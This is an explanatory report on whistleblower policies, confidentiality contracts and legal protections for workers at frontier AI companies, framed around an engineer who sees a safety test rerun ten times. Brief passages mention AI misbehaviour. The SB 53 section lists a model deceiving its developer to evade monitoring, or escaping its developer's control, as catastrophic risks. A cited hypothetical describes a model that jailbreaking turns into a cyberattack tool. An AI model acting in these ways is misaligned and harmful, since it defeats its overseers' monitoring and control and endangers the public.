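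Most of these policies remain hard for outsiders to examine. In 2025 AIWI found that of six companies, the five in the table and the French developer Mistral, only OpenAI had published its policy. Anthropic published its partial policy in December 2025, leaving four companies with unpublished policies. In January 2026 AIWI still listed the policies of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as unpublished.

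The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) notes that the European Union's AI Code of Practice gives publication as an example of a healthy risk culture. Publishing seems unlikely to harm a company, since a description of who receives a report contains no secrets about how to train a model. But AIWI's founder told Transformer that an AI company he did not name had responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

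Workers learn little about what happens to reports even when a company publishes its policy. AIWI wants the companies to publish how many reports they receive, how the cases end and what happens to the people who reported. As of December 2025, it knew of no AI company that published these figures.

### The board

The board of directors can overrule executives, so it is a natural place to take a concern about them. At OpenAI, Compliance can pass a safety concern to the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI told the institute in 2025 that workers could report to a board member or committee, but its 2026 policy does not list the board among the places to take a concern. AIWI found no way in the policy for a worker who disagrees with a review to appeal to the committee.

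A board member would probably ask the executives for an explanation, so the company's leaders would soon know about the concern. Board members are also unlikely to know how often a good team reruns a safety test. They might ask the managers who approved the report, and the engineer could then hear her own manager's answer from someone more senior. The board would be more useful if it asked a specialist who had not worked on the report.

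### Should company lawyers receive reports?

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), in the first version it published, let staff report to any member of the legal team. The National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group whose advice AIWI quotes, tells workers to be especially wary of channels run by company lawyers. Those lawyers must serve the company's interests and may have to defend it if the worker later sues. AIWI adds that the company could claim legal privilege over its discussions of a report, which could prevent the worker from getting the evidence she needs to prove retaliation.

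There is a reasonable case for involving the lawyers anyway, since they know which laws apply, can order staff to preserve records, and serve the company badly if they let it break the law. Companies with more internal reports also tended to face fewer and smaller government fines and fewer major lawsuits, according to a 2020 George Washington University study, cited by AIWI, of nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. The channels may not be the cause, since well-run companies may simply attract more reports. But the study is evidence against the idea that internal channels serve only to bury complaints.

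The argument for consulting lawyers is weaker when a practice is misleading but legal. A company lawyer might correctly conclude that the nine missing runs create no legal problem, but the engineer would still not know whether a competent safety team would have reported them.

OpenAI has since given its Compliance team the central role. AIWI considers this progress, though it remains unclear how independent the team is from Legal and the executives. This change alone might not have helped the employees who warned about monitoring. If the Times account is right, the obstacle was that the people who answered them wanted to keep to the release schedule.

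AIWI also warns that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, involved people who had first reported internally. This figure doesn't show how many internal reporters suffer retaliation, or whether they are at greater risk than people who go straight to the regulator. That comparison depends on the share of all reporters who start internally. If it is 95%, the two groups face the same risk. If it is 75%, internal reporters face about six times the risk, because (95 ÷ 75) ÷ (5 ÷ 25) is about 6.3.

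AIWI's figure of 75% covers successful SEC cases in 2021, which may differ from cases in general. Some extra risk is still plausible, since a company can't easily punish someone for a confidential report it never learns about.

### What retaliation looks like

OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes attempts to dismiss a worker, demotion, reduced responsibilities and a pattern of deliberate isolation, but it excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A manager who wanted to punish the engineer could therefore call a poor review honest feedback, and the engineer would have to show that it was retaliation. xAI told the institute that it prohibits retaliation through dismissal, poor reviews, pay cuts, blacklisting and lawsuits, but it did not select exclusion from meetings or harassment.

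Slow retaliation is particularly hard to detect. OpenAI says it may contact workers 30 to 45 days after it closes certain kinds of investigation, such as those into harassment or retaliation, to ask whether they have suffered for reporting. It does not mention a similar check for safety concerns. Even with such a check, a poor annual review or a smaller share grant might come much later.

Fear of retaliation seems to push some insiders towards anonymity. The Signals Network, a partner organisation of AIWI, says many people choose anonymity for this reason. AIWI counted more anonymous disclosures in a single year than named cases in nearly a decade, though this comparison doesn't show how often companies retaliate.

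The SEC figures cover people who reported suspected wrongdoing, so they are of little use for judging the risk of asking a colleague why a test ran ten times. They also don't provide a reliable rate for frontier AI researchers, whose circumstances differ from those of most employees in ways that could raise or lower the risk.

AI companies have good reason to treat researchers with scarce skills carefully. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that these companies fear their staff will come to see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. A sought-after researcher could also find another job more easily than most employees.

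A worker who raises concerns internally may have more to lose if much of her pay is in shares she has not yet received and only a few companies do comparable work. Leaving her out of meetings would harm the company less than dismissing her and might attract no attention outside. Scarce skills do not guarantee that she would keep her job. Two of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denies that it punished the researchers for speaking out, and the researchers say its stated reason was a pretext.

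## What secrecy rules and contracts let a worker say

If nobody inside the company can explain the ten test runs, the engineer may want to ask someone outside. She then needs to know how much her company lets her say. Its rules are probably strict, some of them for good reasons.

### What the companies are protecting

The most obvious reason for secrecy is money. A better way to train models is worth a great deal until competitors learn it, and a single employee can take it to them. Prosecutors showed that Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. They said he was pursuing business opportunities in China at the time. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, in this case stealing them to benefit the Chinese government. NDTV Profit's *Who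 Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the judge later threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew his actions would benefit that government. The trade secret convictions stood, and Ding received a prison sentence one day short of a year. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing.

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device in an executive conference room, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that OpenAI used its own AI models to trace the device to Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had no authority to use the room, and then told the FBI. Agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed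 him the same day. According to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026), prosecutors later said they had found dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings on his computer, and a photograph on his phone of a confidential document about a partnership with another company.

Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to intercepting conversations, the only charge against him, and denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. In November prosecutors said they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage or stolen trade secrets, though they soon added that his computer held trade-secret material. Judge Alex Tse said when he agreed to release Alfozan on bail, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The case gives OpenAI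 good reason to worry that its meeting rooms could be bugged, but so far it is weak evidence of a foreign plot.

Outsiders also break into AI companies' systems. In 2023 a hacker took details of OpenAI's GPT-4 model from internal chat channels, according to *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters article reprinted by NDTV. In July 2026 three researchers at a security firm got into some of OpenAI's internal systems, and in October another firm said it had reached Anthropic channels where staff discussed sensitive model details. An academic's laptop is unlikely to be safer than these companies' systems, so even if the statistician is trustworthy, the engineer who emails him the log may expose it to anyone who has hacked him.

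Some information would also help attackers directly. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, imagine a company whose tests show that its new model can carry out devastating cyberattacks after a little jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). The company releases the model anyway and misdescribes the results. An employee who published the trick to prove her point would also give it to criminals, but she could tell a regulator that the trick exists without publishing it. The engineer's log is less dangerous. The number of runs would hardly help an attacker, although the test questions might help another developer train a model to pass.

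Wilson and colleagues think companies may exaggerate the danger to trade secrets, since few whistleblowers are known to have revealed any. That is mildly reassuring, but strict contracts may partly explain why so few have.

Workers don't always want less secrecy. NDTV's sources say that before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, some OpenAI staff told executives and the board that lax security meant foreign governments could obtain sensitive information with relative ease. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security programme is working.

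### Working inside a tent

OpenAI's staff call the company's compartmentalisation "information tenting". Only people whom the company has formally "read in" to a project can access or discuss it, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*. The Decoder reports that while one team was building the o1 model under the codename Strawberry, only colleagues with clearance could talk to the team about it. According to Design & Reuse, people on such projects must confirm that whoever they are talking to is in the same tent, so they may have to check who is at the table before discussing their work over lunch.

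The tents don't cover everything. Reuters' sources said that anyone who could access OpenAI's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work, because the company kept most of its code in one place. OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work separately, under strict controls. Both accounts could be true, in which case an engineer's access depends heavily on which project she works on.

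Suppose a company has 2,000 technical staff and admits 60 of them to the tent around a new model. If 12 of the 60 understand safety testing and nine of those worked on the safety report, only three colleagues can give the engineer an informed and reasonably independent opinion. A tent will often leave few such people, because a company tends to admit those doing the work. A statistician two desks away might be able to answer her question in a minute, but if he is outside the tent, she has to treat him much like a stranger.

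She also can't easily find out whether a neighboring team reports its failed runs. Even looking may be risky, since OpenAI's rules cover what workers open as well as what they share. When OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers, it accused them of breaking its policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information. The researchers said that one of them, Jasmine Wang, had accidentally clicked on a sensitive email and told an executive about it, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

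City AM says tenting has frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, so it hurts the company as well. The company could keep tenting and still reduce the problem by giving access to a few safety specialists who don't answer to the project's managers. This would add some risk of a leak, but much less than opening the project to everyone.

### What a confidentiality agreement covers

A confidentiality agreement typically covers almost everything non-public that a worker learns through the job, such as code, model designs, test results, launch plans and customer names. It usually still applies after the worker leaves. It usually doesn't cover information that is already public or the worker's general skills.

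This kind of contract covers much more than trade secret law does. Wilson and colleagues suggest that a company's safety processes could be trade secrets if they give it a competitive advantage, while a result, such as a finding of substantial risk, may not be one. The distinction doesn't help the engineer much, because her contract probably covers the log as non-public information even if it isn't a trade secret.

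Bullock and Arnold write that technology companies often word secrecy agreements so broadly that they appear to forbid workers from reporting serious dangers to the government. Some laws override such terms, and a court might refuse to enforce them, but workers may still be afraid of being sued even if they expect to win.

A worker's question about a threshold, such as how often a developer may repeat a safety test, is harder to classify. The question reveals no fact about any company. But if her contract covers any information "relating to" the company's business, a suspicious lawyer could argue that the question relates to the log that prompted it. The person she asks may also know where she works, and if her company is launching a model next week, he could make a good guess about why she is asking. The contract is unlikely to specify how much she may let him infer.

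A non-disparagement agreement restricts opinions rather than information. The engineer would breach her confidentiality agreement by saying that her team had run the test ten times, even though the remark criticises nobody. A worker can be bound by a confidentiality agreement without being bound by a non-disparagement agreement, as many people who left OpenAI after 2024 presumably are.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

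In May 2024 the reporter Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an unusually severe agreement. It forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, and even admitting that it existed would violate it, according to a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the share of the company they had already earned. In a passage Willison quotes on his blog, Piper says this equity was likely worth millions of dollars.

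Pay in shares and confidentiality agreements are normal at technology companies. But an employment lawyer in California told Vox that the threat to take back shares people had already earned was "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider.

Under OpenAI's termination letter, departing employees had to sign within 60 days to keep their vested units, as its shares were called, according to Hasnain, who quotes the letter from Piper's follow-up story. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after only seven days. That left little time to find a lawyer who could advise on a lifelong promise, and anyone who signed could not ask a friend about the decision afterwards.

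Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, refused to sign so that he could keep the right to criticise the company. He estimated that the equity he was giving up would probably have been at least 85% of his family's net worth. He also pointed out that he was still not completely free to speak, because he had accepted confidentiality obligations when he joined. Under those obligations, he could not have shown anyone a test log, for example.

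The sums have since grown. In October 2025 about 600 current and former OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of shares, an average of $11 million each, according to CzechCrunch's *Včera ajťáci, dnes mají miliony dolarů na účtech*. Of these, 75 people sold the maximum of $30 million. The other 525 or so averaged about $8.3 million, which is still enough to make most people nervous about the terms of their contracts.

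Sam Altman replied to Piper's first story that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said the provision should never have been in any document and that he had not known about it. Even if the company never took back equity, that is weak evidence that the threat was harmless, because a company never has to take anything back if almost everyone signs and keeps quiet.

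Altman's claim that he didn't know is harder to assess. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox then published company documents that undermined both men's accounts, including the 60-day letter with Kwon's signature and incorporation papers with Altman's. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later declared in a court filing that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew (Fortune, 2025), but Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor, so he was not a neutral witness. The signatures are probably better evidence, though they don't prove that Altman understood what he was signing, since executives do sign things they haven't read carefully.

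On 23 May 2024, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed its exit agreement. It also promised not to enforce the ban on criticism and to remove it from its standard departure paperwork, according to NBC Bay Area's *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements*. A spokesperson said the company was "incredibly sorry" for changing the language only then. OpenAI made an exception for agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other, which is why Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that it was releasing "a majority" of past employees.

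In July 2024 OpenAI employees complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to Wilson and colleagues, the employees alleged that OpenAI had imposed harsh non-disparagement terms, made staff give up the rewards that Congress intended for whistleblowers, and required staff to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. They argued that this broke an SEC rule against stopping people from reporting possible violations to the agency. The case was still unresolved in June 2025.

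The last allegation matters most to someone with a concern, because a worker who needs her employer's permission to talk to a regulator has to tell the employer that she wants to. OpenAI has said it doesn't "prohibit" disclosures to law enforcement agencies, but Wilson and colleagues note that this may not amount to a promise not to punish the people who make them.

### What OpenAI and its rivals require now

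OpenAI's 2024 changes left its confidentiality rules in place, and its dismissal of three researchers in autumn 2026 suggests that workers can't easily tell what these rules forbid. The company says that the researchers broke "clear policies" and that it tolerates good-faith mistakes, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The researchers say that OpenAI never told them in writing which information they had mishandled, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. They also say that the company used to encourage staff to draw on independent safety organisations' expertise, and that their former colleagues are now unsure where they stand.

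OpenAI may have good reasons not to describe the information publicly, and it says the breach went beyond what the researchers have admitted. But those reasons don't explain why it couldn't give the three researchers a written account in private. Their former colleagues need to know which conversations OpenAI objected to, because some of them presumably have similar conversations every week.

Much less is public about the contracts at other frontier AI companies, which rarely publish what their staff sign. Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 that any non-disparagement clause it offered would not stop people from raising safety concerns or from saying that the clause existed. The contracts at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are harder to judge. Bullock and Arnold point out that the law did not change when OpenAI abandoned its broad terms, so another company could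 still propose terms just as broad. An engineer at one of these companies therefore can't assume that OpenAI's promises apply to her and would need to read her own contract.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI released its former staff from the exit agreements, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter. They asked frontier AI companies to make four commitments:

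1. Not to use agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with equity that people have already earned.
2. To provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation.
3. To support open criticism and let workers raise concerns about risk with the public as well as with those three, so long as they protect trade secrets.
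4. Not to retaliate against workers who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth is by far the most controversial. A company could reasonably object that this would let any individual decide when to publish its secrets. A company with thousands of employees would be trusting the judgement of whichever one was most alarmed, and nobody can take back a secret once it is public. Managers might also respond by telling safety staff less, which would make concerns even harder to judge.

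The signatories partly anticipated this objection. They accepted that workers should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that they should use the anonymous process first once an adequate one exists. Until then, they argued, workers should remain free to go to the public. This only partly solves the problem, because someone still has to decide whether a process is adequate and whether it has failed. If the worker decides, the objection still partly applies, and if the company decides, it can declare that its own process works. The independent organisation in the second commitment might be a better judge than either.

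The fourth commitment would also be of little use to the engineer at this stage, because it would protect people who publish as a last resort. She wants to show one log to one statistician before she accuses anybody.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) found the signatories' public case thin. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer accepted that confidentiality agreements could explain the lack of detail, but also complained that such letters contain little about what safe development would look like in practice. That seems a fairer criticism, since the signatories could have described good practice without revealing anything about their employers.

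Companies have made the most progress on the letter's first commitment, which is to allow criticism. OpenAI dropped its standard ban on criticism just before the letter appeared, and Anthropic's promise covers safety concerns. Companies have only partly adopted the second commitment, which is on anonymous reporting. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all accept anonymous reports, but none has described a single channel that reaches the board, regulators and an independent organisation alike.

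On the third commitment, OpenAI says that "spirited and highly critical" debates about safety happen there every day. These debates are internal, but the signatories also wanted workers to be able to speak to the public. No frontier AI company appears to have adopted the fourth commitment.

### The engineer reads her contract

Suppose the engineer still works at the company and has signed an ordinary confidentiality agreement but no ban on criticism. She is clearly allowed to quote the published safety report and to say that safety reports in general should list every run. She can also use a made-up model and made-up numbers, preferably not ten, to explain to a friend why repeated testing misleads people.

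She clearly isn't allowed to send an outsider the log, tell him how many times the team ran the test, or describe the unreleased model. Leaving out the company's name wouldn't make this safe if he knows where she works. The same rules apply even if she is only asking for advice.

Secrecy rules and contracts leave many cases unclear. A worker might show a statistician only the published text of a report and ask, "Would you expect this report to mention reruns?" The text is public, but by asking about that particular report she hints at something that isn't. She might instead describe an imaginary company that ran a test seven times. The more closely her story matches the facts, the more useful his answer will be, but the harder it will be for her to claim that she made the story up.

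She could ask her company's legal team where the line is, but they would then know that she was thinking of talking to someone.

Refusing to answer a question can also reveal information. Suppose a statistician asks a worker whether her company reruns its tests. If she would have answered freely had the answer been no, her refusal suggests that it is yes. She can avoid this by telling him before they start that she won't answer any questions about her employer, even harmless ones, and then keeping to that.

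## Which listeners the law protects

The engineer's contract forbids her to describe the ten test runs to outsiders. Some laws override contracts like hers, but whether they protect her depends largely on whom she tells. If she described the log in the same words to a state prosecutor and a university statistician, the law might forbid her company to fire her for talking to the prosecutor but not for talking to the statistician.

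Suppose that she works in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, and that she is an employee rather than a contractor.

### California's frontier AI law

A worker's most specific protection comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. It applies to "frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue count as large and have extra duties. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed the computing threshold in January 2026, and only OpenAI was known to have passed the revenue threshold too. Other companies have probably passed the computing threshold since then, but a worker may not be able to tell from public information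 whether the law applies to her employer.

SB 53 gives the most protection to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of a critical safety incident. Such incidents include the theft of a model that results in injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the definition probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but that courts may have to decide. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition "quite narrow". An engineer who runs safety tests probably qualifies on either reading, but a colleague who trains the model and happens to see the test log may not.

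A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The California Legislature set the bar for a catastrophic risk high. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
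- It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

The Institute for Law & AI notes that a risk of 49 deaths wouldn't qualify, and a risk of several hundred deaths at different times might not either. A cyberattack that a person directs doesn't count, however large it is. This could exclude the case Bullock and Arnold imagined, in which a company releases a model that people can trick into launching devastating cyberattacks. That would depend on how much of the attack the person directs and how much the model does alone.

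The engineer may be better off reporting a violation. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It also requires large developers to follow the safety framework they publish, and those that don't risk a penalty of up to $1 million. Before SB 53, a company that ignored its own safety policy might not have broken any law.

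Whether the engineer can use this rule depends on what the test measured. If it measured whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, a report that hid nine failures could well be illegal. If it measured whether the model gives bad tax advice, SB 53 probably doesn't apply. If the nine failures were software crashes, the report may have been reasonable.

The lawyers Bullock and Arnold (2025) warned in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* against protecting only workers who report breaches of company policy, because companies would then have a reason to adopt weaker policies. SB 53 mostly avoids this problem by also protecting reports of danger. But a large developer still has some reason to keep its framework vague, since it is hard to prove that a company broke a vague promise.

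### Whom a covered employee can tell

SB 53 protects a covered employee who tells the California Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't list outside experts, journalists or friends, and it contains no protection for employees who warn the public, although Tech Policy Press says it does. The Institute for Law & AI says "federal authority" may not include members of Congress.

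Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the worker every month on its investigation. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out anyone the report accuses. A compulsory monthly reply could be quite valuable to a worker whose manager never answers her question.

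A worker can use the channel if she believes in good faith that something is wrong, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause" to believe it. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a worker could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under this part of SB 53 if the company punished her. SB 53 also doesn't explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify her.

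A worker who does meet the standard gets substantial help in court. She has to show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. This matters because motives are hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies. An outsider can't tell who is right, and the burden of proof may decide a case like this.

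A judge can also order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees when deciding. California's Labor Commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, a hundredth of the maximum penalty for a misleading safety report, so the worker's own lawsuit is probably the greater deterrent.

### The rule for every employee

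A colleague who isn't a covered employee can rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law. It protects employees in every industry who have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of federal, state or local law. They can tell a government or law enforcement agency, someone with authority over them, or an employee with the power to investigate. This includes violations of SB 53, so any employee can report them.

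This law also protects employees who give information to a public body conducting an investigation. Around the start of October 2026, California's Attorney General subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI employees with relevant information now have an obvious official to give it to.

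Others can call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes as open to people with information about possible violations of state or federal law. The Institute for Law & AI criticises the state's external channels for not guaranteeing anonymity or confidentiality. SB 53 does exempt covered employees' reports from public-records requests, so a journalist or competitor couldn't use one to get a report.

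The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that section 1102.5 can protect a worker's disclosure even if the listener already knows the facts. The law could therefore protect a worker who reports the reruns to the manager who ordered them. The court's case involved a bar worker who complained to the owner about unpaid wages. She had accused the owner of breaking the law, though, and an engineer who only asks "Why did we run this ten times?" may not have reported a violation.

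The two California laws generally don't protect contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Contractors might be better protected in New York, where the whistleblower law covers them and protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if it threatens only one person. Illinois also protects employees who report such dangers in good faith.

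### Talking to a lawyer

The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a 2016 federal law, lets a worker disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer without liability under trade-secret law, if she does so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Lawyers are the only private outsiders this protection covers. She can also include the secret in a court filing under seal, which keeps it from the public. Wilson and colleagues point out that it remains illegal to give trade secrets to competitors, the media or the public.

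The engineer's contract may mention this immunity. An employer that leaves it out of a confidentiality agreement can't recover certain extra damages and legal fees if it sues her under the Act.

The immunity requires a suspected violation, so she needs to connect the log to some law, such as SB 53's ban on misleading statements. It also covers only liability under trade-secret law, so a company might sue her for breach of contract instead. She might win, but few people want to risk a lawsuit.

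Legal privilege can keep her conversation with a lawyer out of evidence, but it doesn't make the log itself privileged or give her permission to copy company files. She would be wise to describe the problem from memory at first and ask her own lawyer before taking any documents. She should also avoid using her work laptop or bringing a friend to the meeting, since either could undermine the claim that the conversation was confidential.

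The lawyer still can't answer her technical question, but he can sometimes hire the statistician and bring him under the same privilege. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a federal appeals court extended the privilege to an accountant who helped a lawyer understand a client's affairs. The court also said that no privilege exists if the client wants the accountant's advice rather than the lawyer's.

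That is awkward for the engineer, who mainly wants to know what the statistician thinks. Her lawyer would have a better argument if he needed the statistician's help to answer a legal question, such as whether the safety report is materially misleading. Even then, the trade-secret immunity names lawyers and officials but not the experts whom lawyers hire. Going through a lawyer may be the most promising legal way to consult an expert, but the lawyer should work out the details first.

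### Securities regulators

US securities law could protect a worker who reports that her company misled investors about safety. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act mainly protects workers at publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. The Dodd-Frank Act protects people who report possible securities violations to the SEC. In 2018 the US Supreme Court held that Dodd-Frank's protection from retaliation doesn't apply to someone who has reported only inside the company. A worker at a private company who tells her manager first may therefore have no claim under either law if he fires her before she reports to the SEC.

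The SEC also pays people whose information leads to a successful case. Bullock and Arnold report that it has paid more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 whistleblowers since 2012. These rewards give lawyers a reason to take a worker's case without charging her up front. But the engineer would have to argue that investors cared about the nine missing runs. That argument is plausible if the company sold its shares partly on its reputation for safety, but much less so if the test was one of hundreds.

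### The European rules

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects a much wider group, including contractors, job applicants and former workers. The Institute for Law & AI notes that it also protects family members, unlike SB 53, which could matter a great deal to couples in which both partners work in AI. The directive covers reasonable suspicions about breaches of many EU laws, if the person reporting has reasonable grounds to believe the information is true.

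The EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the Act itself from 2 August 2026. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, so a misleading account of a safety test could be a breach. A worker can report internally or go straight to an authority. She can also report a suspected breach to the European Commission's AI Office, which opened a reporting tool in November 2025. The tool lets people report and answer follow-up questions anonymously.

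The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press. She must usually have reported to an authority first and received no appropriate response within the time limit, generally three months. She can go public sooner if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger, that the authority would expose her to retaliation, or that it is unlikely to deal with the breach.

EU countries must also give people free, independent advice on how to report and what protection they have. This comes closer to what the engineer needs than anything in California's law, but an adviser who could tell her how to reach the AI Office probably couldn't tell her whether ten runs is a lot.

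An engineer in Paris or Dublin could rely on her country's version of these rules. An engineer in San Francisco could presumably use the AI Office's tool too, but she might struggle to enforce European employment protections against an employer in California. Two people on the same team, looking at the same log, could therefore have quite different rights depending on where they work.

### What Congress may change

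The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give workers across the United States some of what California provides. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

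The bill would protect current and former employees as well as contractors. They could report violations of federal law, security weaknesses that might let someone steal a model, and a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. They wouldn't have to predict 50 casualties. No contract, including a confidentiality agreement, could waive these rights. But the bill would protect only reports made inside the company or to appropriate government officials. Bullock and Arnold note that it wouldn't cover reports to the media or watchdog groups, and probably wouldn't cover fears about highly speculative future harms.

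Federal action could weaken California's protections. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law overrides it.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would block state rules on AI development for three years, though Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* reports that it would also create whistleblower protections. They later split the draft into separate bills, including the FRONTIER Act, which covers the most capable models. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would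 be "federalized".

The plan had changed by the end of November, after the Democrats won majorities in both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws less strict than the federal one. Anthropic has also circulated a draft federal bill. Wiblin, who strongly opposes it, says it would bar states from requiring companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. Anthropic has promised to rewrite that part.

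These proposals could affect whistleblowers without mentioning them. Section 1102.5 protects a worker who reports a violation of law, so if Congress removed California's ban on misleading safety statements without replacing it, the engineer would have much less to report. If Congress replaced the ban with a similar federal one, section 1102.5 could still protect her, because it also covers violations of federal law.

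### One log and six listeners

The table applies if the engineer is a covered employee at a large frontier developer in California. She tells each listener that her team ran the test ten times and reported only the last run.

| Listener | Does the law protect her? | On what condition | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Yes, if she reports a suspected violation or catastrophic danger | She has reasonable cause to believe it | Whether a neutral question counts as a report |
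| Her own lawyer | Largely | She speaks in confidence to get legal advice; trade-secret immunity also requires a suspected violation | Whether the company could punish her for copying the log or sue over her contract |
| A state official | Yes | She has reasonable cause; if she reports a danger but no violation, she should go to the Attorney General | Whether the missing runs made the safety report misleading enough to be illegal |
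| An independent researcher | Generally no | The company would have to authorise the conversation | Whether privilege would cover a researcher her lawyer hired |
| A friend | Generally no | The company would have to authorise the conversation | Whether labour law would help if the friend were a colleague and they were discussing working conditions |
| A journalist | Generally no | EU rules can protect public disclosure in limited cases | Whether she could use those rules from California |

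The state Attorney General is her safest listener, as long as her suspicion is reasonable. If she showed the Attorney General the log, accused her company of misleading the public and turned out to be wrong, the company still couldn't lawfully punish her for the report. But she would probably have no protection for showing the same log to a statistician to check whether the accusation was fair.

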